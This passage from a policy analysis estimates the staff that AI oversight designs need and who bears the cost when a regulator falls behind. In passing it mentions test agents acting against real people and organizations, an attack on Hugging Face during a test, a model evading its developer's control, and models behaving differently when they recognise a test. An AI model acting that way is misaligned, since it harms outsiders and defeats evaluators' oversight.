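The harm a slow agency does depends on what the law lets companies do while they wait. The same staff shortage can therefore hurt companies under one law and the public under another.

### A workload test

How well an oversight design works when the agency is slow depends on how many days of skilled work each case takes, how many cases arrive in a year, and what happens by default when the agency misses its deadline. The first two show how quickly the agency will fall behind, and the third determines who bears the consequences of the delay.

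Suppose that an agency has 20 evaluators who each work 220 days a year, and that a proper review of one model takes 120 days of skilled work. In a year the agency can complete

20 × 220 / 120 ≈ 37 reviews.

If companies submit 45 models a year, the backlog grows by about eight a year, or by about 17 if a quarter of the agency's posts are empty.

| | All 20 posts filled | A quarter of posts empty |
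|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed in a year | 36.7 | 27.5 |
| Models waiting after one year | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| Wait before a new review starts, after one year | 2.7 months | 7.6 months |
| Wait before a new review starts, after two years | 5.5 months | 15.3 months |

Losing a quarter of the staff more than doubles the backlog, because the agency was already too small for its workload and every review the lost staff would have completed adds to the queue.

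These numbers are invented, and some are generous because they assume that evaluators spend every working day on reviews and never train a recruit or improve a test. On the other hand, a count of 45 models a year would have to include updates and smaller developers' products. At the 2026 pace of about 18 notable models a year, the agency would need only about ten evaluators. How the law defines a new model can therefore matter as much as the hiring budget.

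Model releases also bunch together, which an average doesn't show. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out at almost the same time in September. An agency with ten evaluators could handle 18 models spread evenly over the year, but it would struggle with three in a week.

Besides evaluators, hands-on testing needs security engineers to contain the agents and operations staff who can stop a test at any hour, because agents can act outside the test. In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organizations. If each review in the example also took 30 days of work from these staff, 37 reviews would need five of them. With only three, the agency could complete 22 reviews, and eight of its 20 evaluators would have nothing to test.

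### Prior approval

Under prior approval, a slow agency's backlog consists of finished models that nobody may sell. The delay hurts developers most. A large company can keep selling its previous model, but a start-up with one product has no income until the agency decides. The delay also hurts customers, including security teams that would have used the new model to find flaws in their own software.

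A rule about what a company may sell gives the public the safest default of any design, but it covers only releases. It would not have covered the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during a test.

This default is politically hard to maintain. Two years into the example, even the fully staffed agency would take more than five months to start a review. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to Astra in less time than that, so a company could have a successor ready before the agency began reviewing the original. The company would reasonably complain to ministers.

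The agency could eliminate the queue without hiring anyone by spending 98 days on each review instead of 120. With a quarter of its posts empty, it would have to cut each review to 73 days. Outsiders would see every model reviewed on time, but the evidence on drug-review deadlines suggests that hurried reviewers would miss more problems.

Prior approval is therefore worth having only if the agency can keep up despite vacancies. Keeping up with 45 models a year takes about 33 evaluator posts, which allows for a quarter of them to be vacant. Keeping up with 18 models takes 14. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit, with 36 people in July 2026, would be just large enough to handle 45 models if it did nothing else. A government that expected the next models to be very dangerous might still accept long delays, but it should choose them openly rather than end up with them because hiring was slow.

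The United States is not close to this design. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

### Release unless the agency objects

A law can require a company to notify the agency and wait a fixed time before releasing a model, rather than wait for approval. If the agency doesn't object in that time, the company can release the model.

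American chemicals law has tried both allowing and blocking production when the regulator has not acted in time. Until 2016, a company that wanted to make a new chemical notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could normally start production after 90 days if the agency took no action. Congress then required the agency to make a formal finding on each new chemical before production could start. In 2023, GAO reported that the agency was missing most of its deadlines, partly because of poor workforce planning. The new rule probably led to more careful reviews, but it also meant that a staff shortage companies had barely noticed now delayed their products.

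For AI, much depends on the length of the period. A 30-day period has about 21 working days, so a review that takes 120 person-days needs six people working full time. An agency with 20 evaluators could review three models at once, which would have been just enough for the September releases. With 15 evaluators it could review two, and the third would go on sale unexamined. Its developer could then truthfully tell customers that the government had raised no objection, and many of them would take that as approval.

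Under an objection period, the public bears the consequences of delay, and nobody can see them unless the agency publishes a list of the models it did not examine. American merger law offers another partial remedy. Merging companies normally wait 30 days, but the authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information, which they do in only a small share of cases. A short-staffed agency would be tempted to ask every time, which would turn the objection period into prior approval.

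An objection period can be useful with far fewer staff than prior approval requires. Six evaluators could review 11 of the 45 models each year, which is reasonable if they pick the 11 most likely to be dangerous rather than the first 11 to arrive.

Trump's June order also allows up to 30 days for review, but it doesn't give the government the power to object. As Taft describes it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for that long before they release it to trusted partners. Some in the industry had expected a longer period, PBS reported, though that might have seemed too burdensome. If the testers don't finish in time, the release goes ahead.

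### Orders that lapse and orders that need a judge

Governments can also let companies release models freely while keeping the power to stop dangerous ones. Two American proposals from 2026 do this but differ on whether the government acts before or after a hearing.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July as a shorter successor to their draft Great American AI Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model, including the developer's internal use of it, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

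The expiry dates protect companies from restrictions that stay in force only because nobody has lifted them. But keeping a model restricted for a year would take about four findings. If each took 60 days of skilled work, half as much as a full review, one restricted model would occupy more than one evaluator for the whole year. An agency without enough evaluators would have to let the order lapse even if the danger remained.

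The second proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

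Private evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk, but the department would then have to build its own case. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

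A serious argument for involving a judge is that, unlike the officials who fought over Anthropic's models in 2026, a court would have to hear evidence and give reasons. But a judge with no technical staff would have to settle questions that specialists disagree about.

Court cases would be rare, so the total workload would be small. The difficulty is speed. Suppose that a case takes 120 days of testing and another 300 days of work by lawyers and expert witnesses. To file within two weeks of the first warning, the department would need

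420 / 10 = 42 people

working on nothing else. With ten, it would take more than eight weeks, and the model would stay on sale throughout. An understaffed department would most likely not file at all, and the public would bear the cost.

Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so nobody else could easily step in if the federal government was slow. Anthropic said the wording of the draft's limits on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had taken a stronger line on federal power, calling for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines tied to global revenue.

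Of the two bills, the FRONTIER Act suits a slow agency better, because the secretary can stop a model before the dispute over it is settled. One good testing team and a few experienced lawyers might be enough to make its emergency power credible. Both bills depend on somebody noticing the danger while it is imminent. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before the danger is imminent. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in committee in September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

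### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for AI legislation on November 30. One is that every frontier company should give resident evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

When evaluators are stationed at developers, the number needed depends on how many companies there are, not how many models they release. Four at each of six developers would be 24 evaluators, whether the companies released 18 models that year or 45. Because the evaluators watch work in progress, products don't have to wait for their review. If a third of the evaluators left, the rest would see less, but releases would not be delayed.

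By default, then, development continues, and the public bears the harm from anything the evaluators miss. The design can fail without anyone noticing. A single evaluator in a company of several thousand people would depend on its staff for explanations and would have no one to cover holidays or illness. Even a team of 65 resident bank examiners has missed a large loss. Each company probably needs at least two evaluators, and someone outside who reads their reports and can act on them.

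Amodei first proposed such evaluators in September. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the comparison with bank supervision, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November principles partly address this objection because they would also let the government block releases, training and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

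*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports that power. Amodei hopes the government can avoid contested judgment calls, but Lifland doubts it can while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Resident evaluators could help a little by giving officials months of evidence about how a company works instead of one test score.

Evaluators embedded in the companies could also make ordinary reviews faster, because they would already know the model. If that cut a review from 120 days to 90, the 20 evaluators in the example could complete 49 reviews a year and keep up with all 45 models. But if the agency moved 12 of its 20 people into the companies, the remaining eight could complete only about 20 reviews a year at that pace. The gain depends on finding additional people, possibly from nonprofit evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026)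 says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily and that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

### A 60-to-90-day wait

Amodei also proposes a waiting period for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use such a model to improve future frontier models. The purpose is to slow the process in which each generation of AI helps build the next. The waiting period would not by itself delay sales to ordinary customers.

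The wait starts and ends automatically, so it provides extra time even if nobody at the agency does anything. The developer bears the delay, but its length has a known limit unless the agency extends it, which Amodei would allow. If nobody had examined the model, an understaffed agency might never extend the wait or might always extend it.

A longer period also makes testing easier to organize. The table shows how many people would have to work full time to finish a 120-day review within each period.

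| Period | Working days | People needed for one review | Reviews that 20 evaluators could run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 30 days | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| 60 days | 43 | 3 | 6 |
| 90 days | 64 | 2 | 10 |

The total work is the same in each case, so a longer wait would not clear a permanent backlog. It would help with bunching.

It is uncertain how much the wait would slow AI development. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay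 is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from models by the same forecasting group, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent models would be.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock put its effect at 37 days. Lifland estimates two weeks for the first milestone and four for the second if Anthropic kept to the same wait throughout a period of very fast progress.

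A wait would be hard to enforce because outsiders can see when a company starts to sell a model, but not when its researchers start to use it. A company could therefore break the rule with little risk that anyone would notice. Somebody also has to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to cover. A wait would work best with an evaluator inside each company who could check the records of internal use. With those evaluators in place, the agency might need only three or four people to run the rule, fewer than for any other restriction on a developer.

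### Reviewing fewer models

An agency can also keep up by reviewing fewer models. If a threshold cut the example's 45 models to the 15 most important, full reviews would take 1,800 skilled days a year, or the work of about eight evaluators. Even with a quarter of its posts empty, the 20-person agency could then spend 220 days on each review.

Most proposals set thresholds by computing power and money because officials can check these without testing anything. The FRONTIER Act has several levels of duties, and the basic ones apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer is "very large" if, over 36 months, it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development. Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices are adequate, according to FAI, a think tank. In its June framework,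 Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending.

A threshold limits the agency's workload but leaves the public exposed to risks from models below it. Better training methods make it more likely each year that a capable model will fall below the threshold. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so it would be exempt under the FRONTIER Act and only just covered under Anthropic's proposal.

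The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, makes this hard to correct. The responsible official must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. Lowering one would take an act of Congress. This guards against an agency that wants to regulate ever smaller companies, but if dangerous abilities become cheaper, the thresholds would need to be lowered.

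Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later. An agency would have to test for that, but not very thoroughly. If it spent five days on a quick test of each of the 45 models and gave 15 of them a full review, the total would be

45 × 5 + 15 × 120 = 2,025 days,

or about nine evaluators. The quick tests would take only one of the nine. They would miss some dangers, especially in a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, but they would catch some models that a spending threshold excludes. The classified hacking benchmark in Trump's June order could serve this purpose for one kind of danger. Below about nine evaluators, the agency would have to raise the threshold again or shorten the full reviews.

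### Calling in outside experts

In a crisis, an agency may need dozens of specialists for a few weeks, but it can't hire them in time. LawAI found that even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and that the highest clearances can take more than a year. It recommends a national reserve corps of experts whom the government has vetted and cleared in advance. They would train together, and their employers would have to take them back after a deployment, as with military reservists.

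A roster costs much less than permanent staff. Suppose 100 reservists train for ten days a year at $1,000 a day each, and 40 of them can come at short notice. The training costs $1 million a year, while 40 permanent employees would cost about $18.2 million at IFP's rate of $456,000 each.

The assumption that only 40 would come is not especially pessimistic. Conflict-of-interest rules could exclude experts with AI company shares from the crises where they would be most useful. Employers would also be reluctant to lend people they needed for the same emergency. As an alternative, LawAI suggests retainer contracts, under which an organization promises to supply experts when the government calls. Those contracts would avoid some hiring rules, but the government would have to sign them well before a crisis.

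The people on a roster can't help until the agency calls them up, so if it is late, the public goes without help and bears the consequences. Permanent staff have to recognize the emergency, choose the right people and give them secure access to the model. Even a roster of 100 names would be close to useless without such staff, but a core of perhaps five could do this work and keep the list current.

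The roster could not replace routine testers either. Forty reservists working for 30 days would provide enough skilled time for ten reviews, more than the first year's backlog in the example. But employers that agreed to lend staff for an emergency would soon object if the agency needed them every autumn.

### The designs compared

Disclosure, private verification and liability require less of the agency because companies, verifiers and courts do most of the technical work. But none of them normally stops a release, so more of the harm from delay falls on the public.

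A slow agency can also keep private verification from starting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers and several other sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post critical of the bill, points out that the bill, unlike the earlier draft, authorizes no funding or special hiring powers for the under secretary's office. If hiring took three to six months, the new staff might not arrive until the rules were due. Developers could not hire a verifier until the office had licensed one.

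Liability needs the least preparation, and Amodei wants to keep it alongside regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Keeping liability makes courts a useful backup for a slow agency, although they act only after the harm.

The figures in the table come from the examples and are rough guides to scale.

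| Design | Workload for the agency | Default if the agency is late | Failure when understaffed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 120 days per model; about 33 posts for 45 models a year | model stays off the market | stalled products, then hurried approvals |
| Objection period of 30 days | six people per model under review | release goes ahead | approval without scrutiny |
| Emergency order that lapses | one testing team and lawyers; a new finding every 90 days | no order, or the order expires | dangerous model stays on sale or returns |
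| Court-ordered block | rare cases, but dozens of people at short notice | model stays on sale | no action |
| Evaluators inside companies | at least two people per company | development continues | problems go unnoticed |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | three or four people, plus evaluators inside companies | wait ends on schedule | time passes without tests; secret violations |
| Review threshold with quick tests | about nine evaluators for 45 models | models below the threshold go unreviewed | threshold goes out of date |
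| Roster of outside experts | a permanent core of about five | nobody comes | help arrives too late |
| Disclosure | five to ten skilled readers | companies still have to publish | broken promises go unnoticed |
| Private verification | about five specialists to recheck a quarter of audits, plus licensing staff | existing verifiers continue; without licensing rules, none can start | weak audits pass |
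| Liability | no routine work; experts for each public lawsuit | model stays on sale; courts decide after harm | few or weak public lawsuits; victims must sue for themselves |
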